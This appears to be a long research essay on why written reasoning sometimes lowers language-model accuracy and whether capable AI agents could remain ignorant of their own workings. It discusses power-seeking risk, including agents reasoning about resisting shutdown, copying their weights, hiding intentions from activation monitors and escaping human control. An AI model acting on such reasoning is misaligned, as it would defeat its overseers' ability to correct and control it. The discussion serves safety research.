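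### Words that fit badly or words that mislead

One explanation of verbal overshadowing is that language captures some things badly. If this were the whole explanation for the models, reasoning should do less harm on problems that are easy to put into words. Liu and colleagues also ran a version of the face task in which the five candidates had different descriptions, so that hair or eye colour could help tell them apart. With reasoning, GPT-4o's accuracy still fell from 61% to 32% on 100 problems. In an easier version of the vehicle task, every vehicle had a plate of type 0 or type 1, and the type always matched its class. That rule is easy to state, but with reasoning GPT-4o failed to get the whole list right within seven rounds in 29 of 30 attempts.

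The vehicle results look more like the effect of a poor choice of method, because GPT-4o's default reasoning focused on the wrong details. When the researchers told it to concentrate on the licence plate and first check whether it had seen that plate before, reasoning no longer hurt its performance. It got every list right on the second round, with or without reasoning.

The same remedy helped only slightly on the grammar task. Telling GPT-4o to look for pairs of letters that often occur together, which may be how people sort such strings, raised its score with reasoning only from 64.4% to 68.4%. Having it write several lines of reasoning and vote for the best one helped about as little. When the model answered directly, it may have been using many weak regularities at once that a few sentences of reasoning could not replace. That would be the closest parallel to tacit knowledge, but the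 experiment didn't examine what the model was using.

Giving up a fast, learned response can sometimes help. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) applies the grammar result to tests of implicit bias, which also depend on learned associations, and reports that reasoning reduced bias on some of these tests.

### Spatial questions and the models of late 2026

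Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the six tasks on the models of late 2026. The closest recent work is on spatial questions about pictures, such as which of two overlapping shapes is in front. *Seeing Right, Writing Wrong* (Zhang, 2026) tested 15 open models, whose weights anyone can download, and six leading commercial ones. Of the eight open models that answered the main set of 2,850 questions, six did significantly worse after writing brief reasoning, by 1.4 to 9.2 percentage points. Much of this drop came from one set of drawings in which the shape in front was always the larger one. Without those drawings, three models lost accuracy and one gained.

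Zhang then tested possible causes of the harm. Neutral text of the same length as the reasoning barely affected accuracy, as long as it stood in a separate, finished message. Showing the picture again after the reasoning recovered less than one point of accuracy. So the harm came from what the models had written, not from the amount of text or from losing track of the picture.

A further test used photographs in which one object was to the left or right of another. Zhang kept a model's written reasoning, removed its conclusion, and replaced the photograph with its mirror image, which reverses the right answer. A score of 100 means that the answer always follows the picture, and 0 means that the picture has no effect on the answer. Seven open models averaged 69.6 when answering directly but 3.4 with their earlier reasoning in place, because they relied on what they had already written about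 the objects' positions.

Some models wrote a false sentence even though their activations contained the right information. In three of these models, a probe could identify which shape was in front with 88% to 93% accuracy as the model stated the relation. Correcting the first false claim and letting the model continue made five of six models more accurate than they were without reasoning.

This suggests a simple way to work out when reasoning will help. Let W be the proportion of written statements that are true. Let t be the proportion of true statements that the answer follows, and f the proportion of false statements that it follows. With only two possible answers, departing from a false statement gives the right one, so

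accuracy with reasoning = tW + (1 − f)(1 − W)

Qwen3-VL-32B was right 96.3% of the time when answering directly, but only 90.6% of its written statements were true. It followed practically all of them, so its accuracy with reasoning fell to about 90.6%. Molmo-7B-D's written statements were true 93.0% of the time, compared with 88.1% for its direct answers, but it followed only 79% of the true statements and 71% of the false ones. For example, it might write that F was in front of K and then answer no when asked whether K was behind F. The formula therefore gives an accuracy of 0.79 × 0.93 + 0.29 × 0.07, or about 75.5%. Other open models gained from reasoning because their written statements were more accurate than their direct answers, and they mostly followed those statements.

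The leading commercial models did not show the same harm. On a difficult set of blurred and barely overlapping shapes, asking for written reasoning changed Claude Opus 5.5's score from 85.2% to 84.7%, GPT-6-Astra's from 91.3% to 93.2% and Gemini-4-Argon's from 96.7% to 96.9%. None of the six models became significantly worse at telling which shape was in front. But their "direct" answers often followed hidden reasoning, so this mostly compares two kinds of reasoning. Qwen3.8-Max allowed a cleaner comparison because its reasoning could be switched off completely. Its d′, a measure of how well it told the two cases apart, was 1.76 without reasoning and 1.50 with hidden reasoning. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's d′ rose from 0.38 to 0.56.

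When Zhang swapped the picture after these models had written their reasoning, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6-Astra and Gemini-4-Argon mostly followed the new picture. The other three stuck to their written reasoning, like the open models, but Zhang had switched off their reasoning for the final answer. When Claude Opus 5.5 had misjudged the original picture, a second look didn't generally correct the mistake.

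### More reasoning and harder tasks

Other studies from 2026 also compare the same model with and without reasoning. In *SyntaxBench*, Larni, Nahed and colleagues (2026) asked models whether strings of letters read the same backwards. With four examples in the prompt, Qwen3.6-27B was right 95.2% of the time without reasoning and 88.6% with it, while Gemma4-31B did about equally well either way. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) reports on 12 open models that judged whether a silhouette was symmetrical. Their average accuracy was 58.2% without reasoning and 55.4% with it, a drop small enough to be due to chance. Reasoning raised accuracy on three other yes-or-no tasks.

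According to the survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), accuracy often rises as reasoning gets longer, then falls. Models also tend to write far too much about simple problems and too little about hard ones. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) describes Wu and colleagues' explanation that each extra step adds another chance of error. If every step is right 99% of the time and the model never corrects itself, a chain of 20 steps is right about 82% of the time and a chain of 100 steps about 37%. Short chains can also fail, because they force the model to do too much in one step. *The Deterministic Horizon* itself attributes the errors to a limit on how much a model can attend to.

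Longer reasoning may accompany wrong answers without causing them, though, because models also write more when a problem is hard. In one of the studies *The Deterministic Horizon* summarises, wrong answers used 225% more tokens than right ones. Experiments that set the amount of reasoning in advance are better evidence of cause, and their results vary. *TuringSpace* (2026) gave models 125 interactive visual puzzles, and raising the reasoning effort helped only some of the four models tested this way. Across ten models, the stronger ones did not reason more overall, but they did a larger share of their reasoning on the hardest puzzles.

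Reasoning can also harm performance on hard tasks. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) tested models on questions about what people in a story believe, including what one character thinks another thinks. Reasoning made answers worse on the most complex questions, while extra effort made little difference on simpler ones. This result doesn't fit the advice a new reader might take from the overthinking literature, that models should reason about hard questions and answer easy ones at once.

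### Planning and precise action

The human evidence on self-monitoring comes mostly from studies of movement, so agents that move around are a closer comparison than models that answer questions. Peng, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *How Foundational Skills Influence VLM-based Embodied Agents*, tested Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4 in a simulated home, with and without thinking before each step. The agents saw through a camera and chose how far to move or turn. Thinking improved perception and planning overall, but it made the agents worse at walking to an object they could already see and at turning the camera to centre an object in view.

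This looks much like the Mesh account of human skill, in which thought contributes to strategy while practised routines carry out the movement. Peng and colleagues suggest that reasoning interferes with the "intuitive execution of basic actions", and compare planning with the cerebrum and motor control with the cerebellum. Their experiment doesn't test that explanation. The models produced each turn as text, such as an instruction to rotate right by 15 degrees, and had no practised motor routine like a golfer's. A model that reasons about the angle may simply estimate it badly or correct it too often.

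Their main results also make a general conflict between reasoning and precise action less likely. OpenAI's o3, a model trained to reason, centred the object in 64.2% of attempts, more than any of the other 14 models, compared with 7.5% for GPT-4o. o3 also had the highest success rate at walking to an object. Reasoning evidently didn't prevent o3 from aiming well, though the models differ in too many ways for its lead to show that reasoning helped. All the models date from 2025 or earlier.

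### What reasoning adds elsewhere

These losses should be weighed against large gains in mathematics and other step-by-step work. Liu and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of many studies, which found that reasoning helped mainly with mathematics and symbolic problems. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) reports that models that reason by default averaged 66.5% on a graduate economics exam, while models with no reasoning mode averaged 44.3%. The two groups contained different models, so reasoning may not account for the whole gap. Adding a red herring to the questions lowered both groups' scores by similar amounts.

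Written reasoning should help with coding and long agent tasks for the same reason it helps with arithmetic. An agent repairing a program has to keep track of what it has tried, the test results and what remains to be done, and writing gives it somewhere to record this. The improvement in planning that Peng and colleagues found is consistent with this. Long reasoning can also hold agents back. The survey describes "analysis paralysis", in which an agent makes increasingly elaborate plans without acting. But an agent that never wrote a plan would have trouble with any task too long to complete in one step, so occasional harm is a poor reason to expect capable agents to do without written reasoning.

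### Reasoning about a task and monitoring oneself

The harm from written reasoning in these experiments fits the explicit monitoring account poorly and verbal overshadowing better. The explicit monitoring account attributes harm to attention to one's own performance, as when a golfer attends to her movement in order to say "stop" when the club head comes to rest. Nearly all the reasoning in these experiments instead describes the problem, such as its letters, faces, vehicles or shapes, as when a model writes "the first letter can be F or D."

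Zhang explicitly compares the harm from written reasoning to verbal overshadowing, and the experiments suggest that in models it comes mostly from the content of the text. The open models answered from what they had written, like a witness who relies on her own mistaken description of a robber. Witnesses can also be harmed by describing something irrelevant, such as a car, but there is less sign of this in models, because neutral filler text had no comparable effect. The filler is only a rough equivalent, since it didn't describe anything in the picture.

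Models can also have knowledge that they fail to put into words. *Modal Aphasia* (2025) reports on models that can accurately draw things from memory but cannot describe them. Together with the probe results, this makes it reasonable to say that models have something like tacit knowledge, as long as the term implies nothing about experience.

Written reasoning resembles explicit monitoring in one way, which is that it turns a single answer into a series of steps, each of which can fail. Beilock and Carr thought attention breaks up a putting stroke in much the same way. But a model can break a problem into steps without attending to itself, as a person does when working out a sum on paper.

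Some written reasoning does concern the model's own work, as when a model writes that it has made a mistake, is unsure, or should check a result. Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026), in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, had GPT-4o label such behaviour in 15,282 responses from 15 small open models. Models trained to reason corrected themselves in roughly 21% to 55% of responses, depending on the test, compared with 3% to 15% for the other models.

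If self-monitoring disrupted performance, answers containing these corrections should be less accurate. To control for the difficulty of the questions, the researchers collected eight answers to each of 250 mathematics problems from the same small model and compared answers to the same problem. For the model's reasoning version, answers with a correction were right about 27 percentage points more often than those without one. Answers that expressed doubt were about as accurate as those that didn't in this comparison. Across all the language-only tests, however, doubt was associated with lower accuracy, presumably because models express more doubt about harder questions.

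Nyandwi and colleagues found that reasoning models also did better on mathematics problems when a response contained a flaw, still reaching the right answer in 40.8% of such responses, compared with 17.8% for other models. On a logical reasoning test, reasoning models did worse, at 11.1% compared with 24.5%. These are correlations, and GPT-4o had seen the correct answers when it labelled the responses, which may have influenced its judgements. Even so, there is no sign here that checking its own work generally makes a model worse.

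This kind of checking is closer to monitoring execution than to monitoring mechanism. The model rereads the steps it has written, as a student rereads a proof, without needing to observe the activations that produced them. A golfer can't review a stroke while making it, which may be why checking harms her performance more.

A proper counterpart to the golf experiments would have a model judge strings from an artificial grammar after writing a passage about the strings, an unrelated subject, or its own processing, with all passages equal in length. If only the passage about its processing lowered accuracy, the effect would resemble explicit monitoring. The researchers would also need evidence that the model was observing its processing. They could plant a concept in its activations, as Lindsey did, and see whether the model reported it. Without such evidence, the model might just be writing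 a plausible account, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did when it described carrying the 1.

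## Whether capable AI agents can remain ignorant of their own workings

Claude 3.5 Haiku can add 36 and 59 but can't say how it does it, much as a golfer can putt well and give only a thin account of the stroke. Someone might conclude that far more capable AI agents could be just as ignorant. The argument would run as follows:

1. Human experts reach peak performance without an explicit model of how they do it.
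2. Capable AI agents could be like human experts in this respect.
3. So capable AI agents can remain ignorant of their own workings.

These steps are a reconstruction, because nobody seems to have published the argument in quite this form. Automatists such as the Dreyfus brothers argue for something close to the first step. The second step, which connects the golfer to the machine, is entirely a reconstruction. *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle* (Steven Byrnes, 2019) argues for a more extreme version of the conclusion, but starts from how people might design software rather than from human skill.

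### The case for the inference

One example of an agent that is capable but ignorant of its own workings is enough to show that the two are compatible. Human experts are such an example, even if the cognitivists are right about skill. Montero thinks that experts monitor what they do, but she doesn't claim that a ballet dancer knows which neurons move her leg. If "workings" means the mechanism that produces behaviour, the first premise is hard to dispute.

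Masters's putting study suggests that people don't always need an explicit model as beginners in order to do without one as experts. His learners called out letters while practising and so picked up few rules. Machine learning depends even less on explicit instruction. Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce its errors, and the network doesn't have to represent those adjustments or why they help. Haiku learned to add this way, and nobody could have described its method until researchers traced it.

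The inference is therefore fairly strong if it concerns only mechanism. Concluding that such agents would be safe requires the further assumption that they are also ignorant of whatever an agent would need to know to be dangerous.

### A system with no concept of itself

Byrnes imagines an oracle, a system that only answers questions. It would learn to predict missing pieces of data, perhaps from the whole internet, by building a model of the world. He calls the oracle "self-unaware" if that model gives no special status to the system, its parts or its effects. If it ran on a supercomputer in Mexico, it might learn from the news that an AI project was using that computer, but it wouldn't conclude that it was that project.

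To find a treatment for cancer, people would ask the system for the most likely scenario in which someone discovers a cure in the next ten years, then test the treatment themselves. Byrnes thinks such a system would not manipulate people or try to preserve itself, because it would not know that it was a physical thing in the world.

A golfer knows who and where she is but not how her neurons work. Byrnes's oracle is almost the reverse, since it might read its own source code and learn a lot about how "the oracle in Mexico" works without ever identifying itself as that oracle. Human experts are no precedent for a system like this, so their example doesn't support Byrnes's sketch.

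Byrnes described the idea as preliminary brainstorming, and readers soon found problems. One pointed out that a system that predicts the world will often do better if it knows that it affects the world. This reader expected at least two of Byrnes's three examples, a descendant of the language model GPT-2 and an algorithm resembling the neocortex, to build models of themselves. Byrnes conceded that he had got the third example wrong too. The reader agreed that a self-unaware oracle would probably be safe, but saw no way to tell in advance whether a system would be one. Another reader also questioned the safety claim, because evolution has no concept of itself and still produces something like self-preservation.

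Byrnes himself doubts that the idea works for agents. In a footnote, he says that a self-unaware agent would immediately start modelling itself and adjusting its behaviour to fit the model. An oracle can give an answer and stop, but an agent sees the results of its actions and will act badly if it can't tell those results apart from other events.

### What the risk argument requires

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, examines AI systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion. They make and carry out plans using a model of the world. They also have strategic awareness, meaning their models represent reasonably accurately "the causal upshot of gaining and maintaining different forms of power". Carlsmith worries that such a system may have a reason to seek power, because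 power helps with almost any objective.

He gives two questions as a rough test, one about the effect of getting more computing power and the other "what would happen if I tried to stop humans from turning me off". A strategically aware agent could answer both about as well as a person and would use the same knowledge when planning. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go at a superhuman level, doesn't qualify because its models cover only the board.

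Both questions are about the agent's situation and the consequences of its actions. To answer them, an agent has to know that it runs on computers and that people can switch it off. It doesn't have to know how its weights produce its answers, just as an employee can predict what would happen if she lost her job without knowing any neuroscience. The golfer, Carlsmith's agent and Byrnes's oracle therefore differ in what they know about themselves:

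| | Expert golfer | Strategically aware agent | Self-unaware oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | Knows almost nothing | Need not know | May know, but not as its own |
| Execution | Knows in part | Has to keep track of its plan | Does not know |
| Abilities | Knows well | Needs a rough idea | May know, but not as its own |
| Situation | Knows well | Has to know | Does not know |

Carlsmith sets no conditions on how a system represents the world, as long as people can predict its behaviour by treating it as if it planned with a model of the world. An agent with only tacit knowledge of its situation could meet that standard, even if it couldn't put that knowledge into words.

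Some dangerous plans would require a little knowledge of how the agent works. An agent trying to copy itself would have to know that its weights are in files, and one trying to hide its intentions might benefit from knowing what researchers can detect in its activations. But it could learn both from published papers. Lindsey similarly notes that a model may correctly describe itself as a transformer, the usual design for language models, only because its developers trained it to.

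In later work, Carlsmith uses the example of a robot butler to explain why he expects advanced systems to understand their situation by default. The butler has to know where its body is so that it doesn't knock over the plants, and what time it is so that it can schedule appointments. To judge which jobs it can do, it also has to understand its own abilities. Much of this also applies to a software assistant that answers emails and books meetings. It might not know which server it was running on, but Carlsmith doubts it would need to know this to start scheming.

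The butler example illustrates why useful agents would know some facts about themselves, but a butler could know them all without having thought about what would happen if it resisted being switched off. Carlsmith also accepts that some valuable work, such as writing software, may require less self-knowledge.

It is unclear how much an agent has to know before the risk argument applies. The philosopher David Thorstad, who reviewed Carlsmith's report, asked it to clarify how broad an agent's strategic awareness must be. Eli Lifland, another reviewer, also wanted the concept explained more clearly, although he put the chance of an existential catastrophe of this kind by 2070 at about 30% and Thorstad put it at 0.00002%.

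If an agent qualifies just by knowing that it can't finish a job if someone stops it, many agents will qualify, but most will know too little to threaten anyone. If it has to understand governments, markets and the people who oversee it, an agent that qualifies is more worrying, but it is less obvious that ordinary work would require one. Under either standard, an agent could qualify without knowing how it works internally.

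### Knowledge that experts leave unused

Choking suggests that skilled people do better when they don't think about how they perform. On Masters's theory, though, a golfer chokes by applying rules that she already knows, so choking doesn't show that a capable agent can remain ignorant of its own workings. The golfer has an explicit model of her technique, even though she would do better not to use it while she putts. If she wanted to lose a match on purpose, she could use it by thinking about her wrists. An AI agent like her would also have a self-model, and could consult it whenever that was useful.

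A defender of the inference can reply that choking doesn't always depend on explicit knowledge of technique. The monkeys that failed when offered a jackpot had no stated rules to apply. The defender can also point to Masters's learners, who called out letters while practising and putted well under stress with little explicit knowledge.

This is a good reply to the claim that every skilled performer has an explicit model in reserve. But those learners weren't ignorant in the way a safe AI agent would have to be. They lacked only a set of rules about how to move, and they knew that they were putting, that money was at stake and that an expert was supposedly judging them.

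### Abilities and situation

Most experts know far more about themselves than those learners did. A golfer who can't describe her swing still knows which club will carry the ball over a lake, and when her lead is large enough to play safe. If AI agents resemble her, they will know roughly what they can do and what their situation is, which is most of the self-knowledge in Carlsmith's argument. This is the most serious objection to using human experts as evidence that AI agents would be safe.

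AI agents may know less about themselves than equally skilled people do. Barkan and colleagues found that several leading models became more overconfident as they worked through tasks with many steps. Models trained to reason judged their chances of success no better than other models did, and sometimes worse. Evidently a model can do useful work while misjudging its own abilities.

However, this reply gives up the second premise, since it relies on AI agents being unlike human experts. Overconfidence also does enough harm that developers have a reason to reduce it. When Barkan and colleagues showed models their own earlier failures, some became less overconfident and made significantly better decisions about which tasks to take on. And an agent that overestimates its abilities may still understand its situation. It might try to escape human control and fail, which would be better than succeeding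 but still worrying.

A model's workings also seem to include some knowledge of what it knows. Anthropic found a circuit in Claude that makes it decline to answer questions by default. When a question concerns someone the model knows well, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, a feature for known entities suppresses this circuit and the model answers. It declines when asked about "Michael Batkin", a name it doesn't know. When the researchers activated the features for a known answer, the model fairly consistently said that Batkin plays chess.

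This circuit is a simple, tacit self-model. It represents whether the model has the information to answer, and the model's behaviour depends on it. It is sometimes wrong, as when the model recognises a name, has no other information about the person and makes something up.

### Coaches and developers

Experts may not consult an explicit model while they perform, but somebody usually needs one to improve their performance. Tiger Woods had to think about his swing to rebuild it, and Wayne Christensen didn't notice his mistake on the mountain bike until Kath Bicknell pointed it out. A performance that seems to need no explicit model may depend on one that a coach holds or that the performer uses between competitions.

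For AI, this objection partly supports the inference. Developers can act as the coach by measuring what an agent does badly and changing its training, without the agent learning anything about how it works. Something like this happened when researchers traced how Haiku does addition.

But the developers' understanding is also limited. In 2025, Anthropic said its tracing method captured only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts. People needed a few hours to understand the circuits behind a prompt of only tens of words. Anthropic suggested AI might help make sense of larger circuits.

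If developers hand this research to the model they are studying, the same system becomes both coach and player. Byrnes proposes something similar for his oracle, which people could show to itself while asking how scientists might improve such a system. A model that did this research well would know a great deal about systems like itself. To understand its own workings, it would then only have to recognise that it was one of them, and most AI agents, unlike the oracle, would have plenty of clues.

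### Familiar and unfamiliar work

Practice makes a response automatic only when conditions stay consistent, as Shiffrin and Schneider showed with their letter searches. But people want AI agents partly for work that is new. Carlsmith argues that planning with a model of the world is especially powerful in complex, unfamiliar environments with few chances for trial and error. His examples include creating a profitable product and running a scientific experiment. An agent doing such work also has to deal with people and find out which ways of reaching its goal are available, so it benefits from understanding its own situation.

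A self-model can help a robot when conditions change. *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models* (2026) refers to robots that learn to predict their own structure or movements and keep correcting these predictions from sensor data. In 2006, Josh Bongard and colleagues built an early example, a four-legged robot that could detect from its sensors that it had lost part of a leg and then find a new way to walk. A fixed routine for walking on four intact legs would have worked badly after the damage. But the robot modelled its body, not the program that controlled it, so its self-model left out much of its mechanism.

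Carlsmith himself gives the best reply to the objection, warning that people have a poor record of predicting that AI will need a capacity because humans use it for the same task. The self-driving cars of 2021, he says, had little broad understanding of what was going on, though one might have expected driving to require it. Broad training can also make less work unfamiliar, since a model that has practised on millions of problems may rarely meet one that is new in every respect.

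The warning should also make people cautious about the inference from human experts, because that inference also predicts what AI will need from what humans need. It is slightly safer, since a single example can show that a capacity is unnecessary. But the example shows this only for similar tasks, and putting on a flat indoor green is not much like running a company.

Developers might instead divide unfamiliar work among several specialised systems. In Carlsmith's example of an automated chief executive, one system generates business plans and another predicts their effect on earnings. A third predicts whether human judges would consider a plan legal and ethical, and a fourth breaks it into smaller tasks. None of these systems has to understand the company's strategic position or aim to increase its earnings. Together, though, they form a system that plans strategically, and that system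 may understand things that none of its parts do.

### Monitoring without interference

Self-monitoring may harm people's performance because it uses the limited working memory they need for the task. A machine could avoid this problem by running the monitor as a separate process. Seth Herd (2026), in *Human-like metacognitive skills will reduce LLM slop and aid alignment and capabilities*, describes such a design, Meta-R1, in which one process reasons about the problem while another plans and monitors the reasoning and decides when to stop it. The design made reasoning more efficient and sometimes more accurate.

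A separate monitor can also detect things that a model fails to report. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, gave the open model OLMo 3 32B nine numbered sentences and disturbed its activations at one of them, leaving the text unchanged. They asked the model which sentence they had altered, and trained a simple classifier to find it from the activations. They did this at several stages of the model's training:

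| | Classifier | Model's own answer |
|---|---|---|
| After 8.4 billion tokens of training | 98.3% | 11.1% (chance) |
| Released base model | 99.1% | 89.6% |

If developers connected an agent to a monitor like this classifier, the agent could receive information about its internal state without stopping to look for it. It would then not have the golfer's reason to avoid examining a skill.

A defender of the inference can question whether working memory is the problem. Attention may instead harm an expert's stroke by breaking it into pieces. Written reasoning also made GPT-4o worse at judging strings of letters, even though all the strings stayed in its context. A separate process that only observes the agent should avoid this kind of harm, but one that keeps interrupting it might not.

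The defender can also say that a separate monitor is not part of the agent. Early in OLMo's training, the classifier could detect the disturbance but the model could not report it. Even a monitor inside the agent might provide little self-knowledge. Singh and colleagues point out that a simple rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever activity passed a threshold. Such a rule might detect tampering reliably without representing anything about the model's state as such.

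Whether this reply works depends on where the monitor sends its results. If the results go only to developers, the agent remains ignorant. If they guide the agent's plans, then the system as a whole has the information, no matter which part first detected the disturbance.

The OLMo results don't show that the model can observe its processing in general. When Rubin and colleagues disturbed a slightly later layer of the released model, its accuracy fell from 89.6% to 37.7%. A classifier could also find the disturbed sentence 37.2% of the time in an untrained network with random weights. The location of the disturbance is evidently easy to recover, and a model that can report it may still be unable to report how it adds two numbers.

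### Monitoring that experts do not notice

Herd's main argument casts doubt on the premise about human experts. People have many skills for managing their own thinking, such as recalling their provisional conclusions before changing the subject, or considering how much a conclusion matters before accepting it. Much of the skill is remembering to do these things at the right moment. These skills begin as explicit strategies and become quick and automatic with repetition. Herd thinks this is why people overlook them, just as an expert skier can't identify most of the skills involved in skiing.

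If this is right, an expert could monitor her performance constantly and have nothing to report. Studies that ask experts what they were thinking would miss this automatic monitoring, and an automatist might conclude that there was none. Self-monitoring would then be common among the best performers, although they would not experience it as an extra task.

This argument is hard to test, because a lack of reports is what one would expect if the skills were automatic. Herd acknowledges that psychologists have no method for identifying such skills in detail. His main evidence that language models have fewer of them concerns explicit thinking. In a 2025 study, Kargupta and colleagues compared the written reasoning of 18 models with what people said as they thought aloud about the same problems. The people spent more time thinking about how to approach a problem, and the models often rechecked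 claims they had already verified. Herd expects newer models to be somewhat better at this.

Some evidence also suggests that models contain monitoring signals that go unused. Researchers have trained classifiers that predict from a model's activations whether its answer will be correct, and have used them to shorten its reasoning without reducing accuracy. Herd compares these signals with the brain's signals of conflict and error, which help people learn when to stop and think.

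Herd's argument suggests that very capable AI agents will have some way of monitoring their thinking, whether or not they can describe it. But this would not give them all the knowledge that Carlsmith's argument involves, since an agent can know when to double-check a sum without knowing who can switch it off. One reader of Herd's post objected that AI systems already contribute to science with much less metacognition than an equally capable person would have. The reader suggested training systems to be capable but poor at metacognition, to see how much ability they would lose.

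### From "can" to "will"

Even if AI agents can remain ignorant of their own workings, they may not in practice. Someone can live in Paris for years without learning French, but most people pick some up. What agents learn about themselves will depend on their training data, what developers reward and what people use them for.

Training data already contain a lot about AI. Carlsmith observes that training on large amounts of internet text is a poor way to limit what systems understand about their strategic situation. Developers could remove the most revealing documents, but a sophisticated system might infer the missing facts from information that looked harmless.

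Developers also have reasons to train for self-knowledge directly. People ask models how confident they are, or whether a change to a question would change the answer. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) tests how well such self-reports match what models do. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs, made these reports more accurate in three families of open models, and the improvement carried over to new kinds of question. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to teach models to recognise which problems they could solve, while largely preserving their ability to solve them. This is commercially useful because a small model on someone's own device can then send only the difficult problems to a larger one.

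Some self-knowledge appears even when nobody trains for it. During ordinary training on text, OLMo learned to locate the disturbed sentence. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) describes earlier studies in which models learned a rule from examples that never stated it and could sometimes state it afterwards, which an expert with purely tacit knowledge could not do.

Other results suggest that models often describe themselves without observing themselves. *Agentic Large Language Models* reports that when researchers asked models whether sentences were grammatical, a model's answers matched its own internal probabilities no better than they matched those of other models. Singh and colleagues re-examined an experiment in which models learned to predict labels that researchers had derived from the models' activations, and found that a classifier that saw only the input did as well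 as the models. When the labels had nothing to do with the meaning of the text, the models did little better than always choosing the more common label.

These results matter more for whether models can introspect than for Carlsmith's argument. If an agent reads that its developers can retrain it, it can plan around that fact just as well as if it had discovered it by introspection. Training could therefore produce agents that know a lot about their abilities and situation but, like human experts, almost nothing about their own workings.

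Carlsmith thinks it is worth exploring how far developers can avoid giving AI systems knowledge of their own situation. Developers who did this would have to give up some useful applications, and a competitor might not make the same choice. Assuming strategically aware planning systems become feasible by 2070, Carlsmith put the chance of strong incentives to build them at 80%, while Thorstad put it at 20%. Carlsmith says he would take substantial comfort from learning that these systems were not uniquely useful.
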